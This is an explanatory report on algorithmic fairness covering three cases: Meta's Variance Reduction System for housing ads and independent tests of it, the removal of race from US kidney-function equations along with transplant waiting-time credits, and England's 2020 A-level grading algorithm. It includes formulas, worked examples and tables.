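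Removing targeting options also did not change how Facebook delivered ads. Once an advertiser has chosen an audience, Facebook decides which members of it will see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting to separate Facebook's choices from the advertisers'. Delivery was still skewed by sex and race, as Imana, Shen and colleagues recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). For example, the number of women who saw an ad for a janitor job depended partly on how Facebook interpreted the ad's image and text. Some advertisers told ProPublica they were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried.

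Predicting who will respond to an ad saves advertisers money and spares users ads they don't care about. Few people would object if mostly golfers saw an ad for golf clubs. But someone looking for a flat can't respond to an ad she never saw. If the system learns from past clicks, it may then show similar ads to fewer people like her, creating a feedback loop. Meta (2023) accepted that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot target by sex, age or postcode.

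In the same month as the 2019 settlement, the federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department filed the resulting lawsuit together with its settlement. ProPublica describes the suit as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and paid the maximum penalty of $115,054. Meta also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system to correct ad delivery itself. If the two sides had failed to agree on targets for the system, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have continued its case.

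Outside pressure is better documented here than for COMPAS. Meta said it was making the change partly in response to "civil rights groups, policymakers and regulators", according to RISMedia's *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation* (2022). Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that earlier negotiations had failed to deal with algorithmic bias. He said the settlement showed that dealing with it had been feasible and that the obstacle had been a lack of will.

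### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's solution, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it, then changes the ad's bids to make the two groups more alike. It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on someone's screen.

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group in that audience, such as women, the system calculates two ratios:

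eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group in the past 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in that time

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio is roughly what an advertiser would get by placing the ad in random slots among all those the audience sees. Any departure from it therefore comes from the way the platform matches this ad to people. Variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

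variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. In other words, if the ad has had 1,000 impressions, 100 of them would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the system does the same sum over four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

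The correction takes place in the auction that Meta runs whenever it has a space to fill. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. In an invented example, an ad for a flat has a bid of $10, an estimated action rate of 2% for a certain man and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25 (10 × 0.02 + 0.05), so it loses to a shoe ad worth 0.27. If men have seen too little of the ad for the flat, the system can multiply its bid by, say, 1.2, which raises its total value to 0.29 and lets it win. If a group has seen too much of an ad, the system can lower the bid instead.

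A machine learning module raises or lowers each bid. Meta gives it a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figures for the ad, but not the viewer's sex or race. The module has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. This can work only if the summary is at least a partial proxy for sex and race. The system therefore corrects the skew in delivery using the same kind of correlation that caused it.

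To measure variance, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a postcode's share of all Black Americans is four times its share of all white Americans. A person with that surname and postcode has odds of 1.6 (0.4 × 4) to 0.6 of being Black rather than white, or a probability of about 73%. Meta counts people in a group if their probability of belonging to it is at least 50%, so it would count this person as Black, but it would be wrong for about one in four such people. Meta adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

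### The targets and the paid reviewer

The settlement measures success by coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is below a limit, so it does not require every ad to have a low variance. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in stages over the year. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

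| Variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, and Meta met those too.

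A limit of 10% is looser than it may sound. The ad in the earlier example, with 40% of impressions going to men and 60% to women, would meet it. Men's rate is two-thirds of women's, which would fall short of the four-fifths guideline for hiring. An ad could also meet the 10% limit without reaching anyone in a small group. If Black users account for 8% of eligible impressions and receive none of an ad's impressions, the variance by race can be as low as 8%. The ad would miss the 5% limit, but up to 39% of the larger ads are allowed to.

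Meta nominated the consulting firm Guidehouse to check its compliance, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid the firm's fees. Guidehouse calculated its coverage figures from totals that Meta supplied, so they matched Meta's to the decimal point. It also tested Meta's procedures on artificial data. In its report on early 2024, Guidehouse found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because advertisers had also tagged them as employment or credit ads. A fault in Meta's sampling had also made some estimates of the eligible audience less reliable. Neither mistake was large enough to make Meta miss a target. These findings were useful, but Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own, so it had little means of discovering whether Meta's totals were wrong.

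### What happened when outsiders ran the ads

Imana and colleagues placed each test ad twice, with the same image, budget and type of audience, but declared it a housing ad only once. Declaring an ad as housing switches on Meta's Variance Reduction System. They used ads for products and services other than housing, including a hair product, golf, two universities and financial services, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that its advertiser has not declared.

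Imana and colleagues drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. Each audience had 30,000 people, split equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report the race of people who see an ad, but it did report the market area they were in. The researchers therefore chose only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others, so that an impression's location revealed the viewer's race. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs.

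The system worked on the measure that the Justice Department chose. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs of ads without the system, and with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was little variance by sex to correct, since it was below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

When the system was on, the average number of different people who saw an ad also fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because an ad with a fixed budget costs more per person if fewer people see it. Advertisers, not Meta, bore this cost of compliance, and some people no longer saw their ads.

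Imana and colleagues expected that, without the system, the ad for the hair product would reach mostly Black women. They compared its reach with and without the system six times, three by race and three by sex. In four comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other had no matching gain. A 10% loss of reach might be justified if the ad then reached people who would otherwise have missed an opportunity, but most of these comparisons show levelling down, with no group gaining.

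However, levelling down may do less harm in housing than in lending. A vacant flat goes to one household whether 900 or 1,000 people see the ad. If a landlord can fill the flat either way, who sees the ad matters more than how many people do. But home-seekers who see fewer ads have less choice, and a small landlord may struggle to pay 12% more to reach them.

### Employment and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing ads. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads in the United States in October 2023, although no court had set targets for them.

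Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, this time declaring it an employment ad or a credit ad.

| How they declared the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not in any special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

They estimated the eligible ratio at 42% Black, so the variance for the employment and credit versions was roughly 13% to 18%, above the 10% limit for housing. This was one ad for a product with an unusually skewed audience, so the system may do better with ordinary job ads. But the housing version of the same ad met the limit every time, which suggests that Meta could have achieved the same for employment and credit but chose looser settings.

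The comparison also helps with a weakness in the main experiment. Declaring an ad as housing may do more than activate the Variance Reduction System, because Facebook said in 2019 that its new portal would limit the algorithm's use of sex and race. That portal also handled employment and credit ads, and their delivery barely improved, so most of the improvement in housing ads probably came from the system.

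### What an ad can get away with

The targets are based on impressions, so repeat views by the same person count separately. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, the ad's variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men see it. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, which counts each person once.

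Weighting the eligible audience by past impressions creates a related problem. Suppose an audience has 500 men and 500 women, and in the past month each man saw 400 ads and each woman 600. The eligible ratio is then 40% men and 60% women, so the variance in the earlier example would fall from 10% to zero. The weighting makes sense for isolating how the algorithm delivers a particular ad, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to give men and women an equal chance of hearing about a flat. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that such a target should not depend on earlier ad delivery.

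The coverage targets also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. Meta may leave 19% of the larger housing ads above the 10% limit for race, and the terms do not prevent it from choosing the largest. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total, because Meta publishes figures for political ads. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, though tests with $20 ads could not have detected it. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail. Alternatively, the targets could apply separately to small and large advertisers.

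The terms also do not prevent levelling down. If an ad has 400 impressions among men and 600 among women, Meta can bring the variance to zero by cutting the women's impressions to 400. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions do not fall.

The system measures only sex and race, and measures them separately. It would not detect that an ad reached almost no disabled people, although the Fair Housing Act protects them. It can also miss disparities between combinations of sex and race. In an audience split equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, an ad could go only to Black women and white men. Both variances would still be zero if half the impressions went to each of those two groups, because each sex and each race would then receive half.

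### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method, to see whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. They ran separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in every group, and at a lower cost per person.

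Imana and colleagues offer this as proof that a cheaper method exists, not as a finished design. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by sex, so Meta would have to split their budgets for them. It would also have to rely on estimates of race, whereas the experiment used voter records. A separate budget for each race treats people differently because of race, and a court might see that as disparate treatment, a risk they do not discuss. Meta's method is less exposed to that objection because its module never receives anyone's race, although this also makes the method harder for advertisers to understand.

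### How far to trust the experiments

The biggest uncertainty is the baseline. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. This is somewhat circular, because if the system had pushed every ad too far in the same direction, the average would have shifted too and the variance would still have looked small.

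The voter lists were half Black and half white, but Meta could not match every voter to an account, and the matched audience was about 43% Black. Under the system, an average of 42% of impressions went to Black users. The closeness of these figures is a partial check that makes a large hidden error unlikely, though the first is a share of people and the second is a share of impressions.

The two versions of each ad also went to different people, because otherwise they would have competed with each other in the auction. Some differences in cost and reach may therefore come from competition with other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. The result for race was the same in all 18 pairs, so it is much more reliable than the estimate of how much reach was lost. All the audiences came from one state and included only Black and white voters,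 so the experiments did not test how well the system works for Hispanic users.

### After court oversight

Meta had to run the system and report on it only during the settlement's term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. Searches of news coverage, government pages and Meta's own pages found no public record of whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads, keeps to the old targets or pays anyone to check.

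Public reporting stopped well before the oversight ended. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reviewer's reports on its website "on an ongoing basis", but as of July 2026 the page had not been updated since. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. On the settlement's four-month schedule, five more reporting periods would have ended before the oversight did. The reviewer may have sent reports for those periods to the department and Meta without either publishing them.

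The restrictions on targeting appear to still be in place. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* barred housing advertisers from targeting people by sex, postcode or resemblance to existing customers, and generally by age. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found Meta's help page on these categories almost identical on 28 June and 1 August. But the restrictions date largely from the 2019 settlement, and researchers had already shown that they were not enough to prevent skewed delivery.

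Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for developers of advertising software, lists no change to the Variance Reduction System up to 5 November. This is only weak evidence that the system is still running. Advertisers never saw its adjustments to their bids, so Meta could switch the system off without changing anything developers use.

The log records a change that affects outside testing. On 22 June 2026, five days before oversight was due to end, Meta replaced the market areas in its advertising reports with another company's. Imana and colleagues had used the old areas to infer race, so researchers would have to rebuild their audiences around the new ones. The change applies to all advertising, and nothing suggests that Meta meant to obstruct audits.

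The Justice Department had also promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during the settlement's term. It could bring a new case if delivery became skewed again, but that is unlikely now that federal agencies have abandoned disparate impact. An independent test may be the quickest way to find out whether the system is still on. Repeating all 36 pairs of ads at $20 an ad would cost $1,440 in advertising.

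## Kidney function estimates: removing race from a formula and correcting past results

For about twenty years, American laboratories included race in a formula for estimating kidney function. From one blood sample they calculated two results, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. The higher result could delay a Black patient's entry to the transplant queue. Most institutions that change a test or score apply the change only to future cases. The national transplant network also corrected past cases by having hospitals search old records and crediting thousands of Black patients with the waiting time they had lost.

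### Why the formula included race

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. It is roughly 100 millilitres in a healthy young adult, and a rate below 15 counts as kidney failure. Doctors can measure it directly by injecting a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this is slow and expensive. They normally estimate the rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A higher level probably means the kidneys are filtering less.

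Researchers develop the equation for estimating GFR from creatinine using data from people whose GFR they have measured. The 2009 version, from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, used data from 8,254 people in ten studies, according to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*. Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation that ignored race would therefore have underestimated Black participants' GFR on average, so the researchers multiplied their estimates by 1.159. A 1999 equation had multiplied them by 1.21.

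This was a fairness standard, though few people called it one at the time. An estimate of 40 was supposed to mean the same kidney function, on average, in both groups, much as Northpointe wanted a COMPAS score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending.

Doctors usually explained the difference by saying that Black people have more muscle, a claim with little evidence. An Associated Press report carried by WHYY traces the adjustment to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. That explanation has been discredited, but newer data again showed the average difference in creatinine. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes it to culture more than biology. A group average is a poor guide to one person, and the formula offered only "Black" and "not Black", with no option for someone of mixed ancestry.

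### What the multiplier did at the threshold of 20

An American adult on the kidney transplant list starts to gain waiting time when their GFR, a measure of kidney function, is 20 or lower, or when they begin regular dialysis. Each day adds 1/365 of a point, and waiting time is the main factor in ranking people for a compatible kidney, as the judge explains in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw).

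Suppose a blood test gave an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. A white patient with that result qualified. For a Black patient, the laboratory multiplied 18 by 1.159 and reported 20.9, which was above the cutoff of 20. The adjustment kept any Black patient with an unadjusted estimate between 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) and 20 from qualifying. A patient whose estimate fell by 2 a year took about 1.4 years to cross that range, and a slower decline meant a longer delay.

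Dexter Welch, a Black patient in Tennessee, had a test in September 2011 that estimated his kidney function at 23 with the race multiplier and 19 without it. His waiting time did not begin until April 2018, when he started dialysis. In late 2023 his hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, found the old result, and the network credited him with 2,417 days, worth 6.62 points. But he could not use them, because he was so ill that the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022.

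### How the profession changed its mind

Doctors had questioned the multiplier in print since at least 2011, when Toni Martin criticised it in the *American Journal of Kidney Diseases*. Medical students later campaigned against it, and some hospitals acted before any national body did. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017, and the University of Washington's hospitals followed in 2020 after a student pressed for the change.

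In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, set up a task force. Over ten months it compared the alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy, the availability of the tests and the consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. In September 2021 it recommended that every American laboratory immediately switch to a new equation that does not include race.

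The first hospitals to act had mostly just deleted the multiplier, as European insurers had deleted sex from their pricing formulas. The 2021 equation is different because its developers recalculated all the other numbers too. With creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and for anyone whose level is above normal, it is

estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ κ)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and women's results are then multiplied by 1.012. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 would get these results.

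| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The new estimate falls between the two old ones. The Black patient now qualifies for waiting time. The other patient still qualifies, but a man of the same age whose old estimate was 19.5 would now get 20.7 and would not yet qualify.

### Did removing race make the estimates less accurate?

Critics of the change said it would make estimates less accurate. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, tested it against direct measurements in people whose data had not been used to fit it. The median errors they found, in the same units as GFR, partly support the critics.

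| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation replaced an overestimate for Black participants with an underestimate of almost the same size. The error for everyone else grew from 0.5 to 3.9. The difference between the groups more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5, so the 2021 equation is less fair than the one it replaced if the standard is equal accuracy. These figures are medians for people who mostly had much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates, and the errors at estimates near 20 are probably smaller.

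Defenders can reply that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An overestimate can delay diagnosis, treatment and referral for a transplant, and Black Americans are over three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. An underestimate brings a patient to a specialist sooner, perhaps unnecessarily. The errors for individuals are also much bigger than any of these medians. For every equation Inker and colleagues tested, at least 85% of estimates were within 30% of the measured rate, which for a person with a true GFR of 20 means anywhere from 14 to 26.

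However, the new equation harms some other patients. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that using it lowers the estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Some of the people who no longer have the diagnosis never needed it, but others will now be diagnosed late.

The task force also kept sex in the formula. Wisconsin's justices had accepted COMPAS's use of sex because ignoring it would misclassify both men and women, and the same statistical argument applies to race in kidney estimates. Supporters of the task force's decision have to argue that race is a worse variable because it is a social category that varies with who fills in the form. That is reasonable, but it is a moral and practical judgement about which differences a formula may use, and it can't be resolved with Inker's figures.

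The professional federation for European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation but without the Black multiplier, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe, according to *CYSTATIN C*. This keeps estimates more accurate for most patients there, but by Inker's figures it also gives Black patients the largest error in the table.

A better test, which measures the blood protein cystatin C, would ease the conflict because the protein's level does not seem to depend on race. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine had an average bias of 1.8 in both Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was very uncertain. The cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and many laboratories do not offer it.

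### Drug doses, trials and donors

Doctors use the estimate for much more than transplants, and a lower number does not always help the patient. For example, doctors are not supposed to prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, to patients with a GFR below 30. A 50-year-old Black man whose old estimate was 32 would now get about 29 and might have to stop taking it. But the old error was also risky, because a doctor who overestimates a patient's kidney function may prescribe too much of a drug that the kidneys clear. The change affects only some prescriptions, because many drug labels rely on the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976, which uses creatinine, age, weight and sex and has never included race.

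Clinical trials often exclude people whose estimates are below a cut-off, so lower estimates could exclude some Black volunteers. The same change could also make more Black patients eligible for trials of treatments for advanced kidney disease. Trial organisers can avoid the problem by using cystatin C for people near the cut-off.

Removing race from the formula might make a healthy Black volunteer seem to have kidneys too weak to donate one. An estimate is no substitute for a direct measurement before donation, which will reveal the mistake unless the hospital has already turned the volunteer away after the first blood test.

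### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs, acted in two steps. First, from 27 July 2022, it prohibited hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function for OPTN purposes. This did not help people already on the waiting list who had joined it late because of the multiplier.

The second step was to restore the candidates' lost waiting time. Under OPTN's original proposal, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, hospital participation was "encouraged, but not mandatory". The final version made it compulsory. The board approved that version unanimously in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. UNOS,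 the United Network for Organ Sharing, is the non-profit contractor that has run the network for decades.

Hospitals had a year to notify their patients, check the whole kidney list and send in requests. To qualify, a patient had to be registered on the list as Black and have an old test result above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. For the 2009 equation, that meant a test taken while the patient's unadjusted estimate was between 17.3 and 20. A patient whose unadjusted estimate fell from 25 to 15 between two blood tests had no such result.

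Many patients had no usable records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction. Of these, 109 received one, and 104 did not because the hospital could not get their laboratory results. The others had died, left the list or already had a transplant. The correction therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly for years. Those who learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed had fewer past results to submit, though some of them may have lost just as much waiting time.

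### Who got kidneys

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using the network's records from January 2022 to June 2025. By the end of that period, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, as HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports. Of those candidates, 7,484 had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

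Some of the 7,484 would have had a transplant anyway, so Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the policy's effect by comparing trends before and after it began. The transplant rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then declined slowly. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* presents the decline as a sign that structural barriers remain. They may well remain, but the decline is weak evidence of them because the rate fell equally fast for everyone else.

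The study found no significant change for other candidates when the policy began. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University School of Medicine wrote in an accompanying commentary that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. That is a little too strong. When one person moves up a queue for a scarce organ, others move down. Black candidates made up 31% of those in the study, so if their gain had come entirely at other candidates' expense, the others would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The 95% confidence interval for the other candidates runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7, so the study rules out a loss as large as 2.4 but leaves room for a smaller one.

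Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Khazanchi suggested that some had never had the test before their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had more staff to search old records than others. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed requiring hospitals to document how they confirm each patient's race and look for records, and to tell every patient the result. Poff (2025) reports in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that transplant hospitals were the only type of member to oppose the proposal in public comments. Many objected to having to notify patients who had registered since January 2024. The committee kept that requirement but gave hospitals a year to meet it. The board approved the rules in June 2025.

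In October 2024 the network also stopped factoring in whether a donor was Black in the index it uses to grade donated kidneys, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026).

### Is it unequal treatment to restore time by race?

White candidates can't get this credit, whatever their old test results show. The network justifies this by saying that only Black patients could have lost time because of the multiplier, since laboratories applied it only to them. To qualify, a Black patient also needs a record showing that the multiplier caused them to lose time. The US Employment Service, by contrast, had adjusted every Black applicant's test score without checking whether the test had misjudged that person.

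Under the ordinary rule, time before registration counts only if the patient was on dialysis. A white patient with Welch's medical history would have had an estimate of 19 in 2011, started dialysis in 2018 and registered in 2019. That patient's waiting time would start in 2018, while Welch's now starts in 2011. The network is assuming that Welch would have joined the list on the day of his blood test, which few patients of any race do. But the white patient's doctor, who saw 19 on the report, had a reason to put the patient on the list, whereas Welch's doctor saw 23 and had none. Nobody can know when Welch would have registered. The credit is probably too generous to some patients who get it, and patients without records get no credit.

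Nobody appears to have sued over the credits for lost waiting time. However, America First Legal, a conservative group, argued that a Medicare programme that pays hospitals according to their kidney transplants was unlawful because it encouraged them to set racial equity goals. The Biden administration had called the equity plans voluntary. In June 2026 Medicare's administrators removed that part of the programme and wrote that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026). The quoted passages do not mention restored waiting time, but opponents of the credits could cite the same principle, even though it also rules out the old multiplier.

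### The patients' lawsuits

Black patients have sued UNOS and several hospitals over the past use of the multiplier. They rely mainly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal financial assistance. Because the formula used race explicitly, they can allege disparate treatment, and the health department's withdrawal from disparate impact does not affect that claim. But they have to prove intentional discrimination, and Vanderbilt says it applied an accepted medical standard in good faith.

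In Welch's case, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in February 2025 that Title VI did not cover UNOS, because the government was paying it for a service, not giving it assistance. The judge let the Title VI claim against the hospital continue. In February 2026, a judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a similar claim against UNOS by a Black veteran, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, since Welch's claim against UNOS had also survived a motion to dismiss and failed only when the judge examined the contract.

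UNOS has also argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. That may be accurate, but under its rules UNOS accepted the resulting numbers for years. In Los Angeles, Anthony Randall is suing UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai, and wants to represent other Black patients. In February 2026 the judge was still considering whether to allow a class action, which could cover thousands of people, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

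## England's 2020 A-level grades: an algorithm withdrawn after four days of protest

England dropped an algorithm for exam grades four days after publishing its results, whereas kidney patients in the United States waited years for anyone to correct the effects of a formula. A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, usually in three subjects, with grades from A* down to E, and U for a fail. Universities make offers in spring that depend on the grades pupils get in August, so a pupil who falls one grade short can lose their place.

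On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. He then directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades, as far as possible, similar to that of earlier years. Fairness therefore meant consistency between years, so that an A in 2020 would be worth the same as an A in 2019.

Schools submitted the grade each pupil would probably have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils in order. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. Research cited in its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) suggests that teachers overestimate about a third of grades and underestimate a sixth, but are good at ranking pupils. The grades they submitted in 2020 would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% to 37.7%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed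 said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

### How the model worked

For classes above a certain size, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. It started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them for any change in the pupils' results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, using national data on how pupils with similar GCSE results had gone on to do at A-level. For each grade, the calculation was:

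predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

Each share is the proportion of pupils with that grade or higher. The expected shares are those the school would have if its pupils did as well as similar pupils nationally. The factor r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, so the records had less influence when fewer pupils had them.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*. Based on GCSE results, the expected share was 5.2% for those pupils and 6.5% for this year's stronger class. With r at 0.89, the predicted share was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. That is about three pupils in a class of 35, so the top three in the ranking got an A*. The model also predicted that about 3% would fail, so the pupil ranked last got a U, whatever grade the teacher had suggested.

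Finally, the exam boards put all the country's pupils in each subject on a single scale and adjusted the grade boundaries so that the national grade totals were close to those predicted.

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total for the past years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this figure was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the exam boards blended the two. A class of 4 with 12 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 6, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 90%.

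Because teachers had been generous, this rule favoured subjects with small classes. The share of A and A* grades in Latin was 19.7 percentage points higher than pupils' GCSE results predicted, compared with 0.4 points in maths.

### The best pupil in the wrong school

Suppose a school has entered 60 pupils for A-level maths over the past three years. None got an A* and three got an A. This year it enters 20 pupils, whose GCSE results are similar to those of the earlier pupils. The teacher ranks Leila first and expects her to get an A*. The algorithm predicts no A* grades and one A for the school, so Leila gets the A. Her coursework and mock exams can't raise her grade because they could affect only her rank, and she is already first.

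Outstanding GCSE results would hardly have helped Leila. In Ofqual's illustrative national figures, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*. If Leila were in that tenth and none of her predecessors had been, her results would raise the class's predicted share of A* grades by about 1.8 percentage points. In a class of 20, that is about a third of one A*, which rounds down to none. Her results would also raise the predicted share of grades at A or above from 5% to almost 9%, enough for two pupils, so the pupil ranked second would benefit most. Leila might still get an A* if the boards lowered the boundary nationally, but that would depend on national totals, not her work.

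Ofqual had considered predicting higher grades for schools whose results were improving. It decided against this because improvement rarely lasts. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results two years running. The decision makes sense when forecasting for schools in general, but it meant no upward adjustment for pupils at a school that really had improved.

### The results of 13 August

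The model lowered 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, raised 2% and left the rest unchanged. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but about 25,000 fell by two grades or more. Real exams would also have given many of these pupils lower grades than their teachers did, so a lowered grade was not necessarily a mistake. 27.6% of entries got an A or A*, up 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

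The increase varied by type of school.

| Share of entries at A or A* | 2019 | 2020, by the model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

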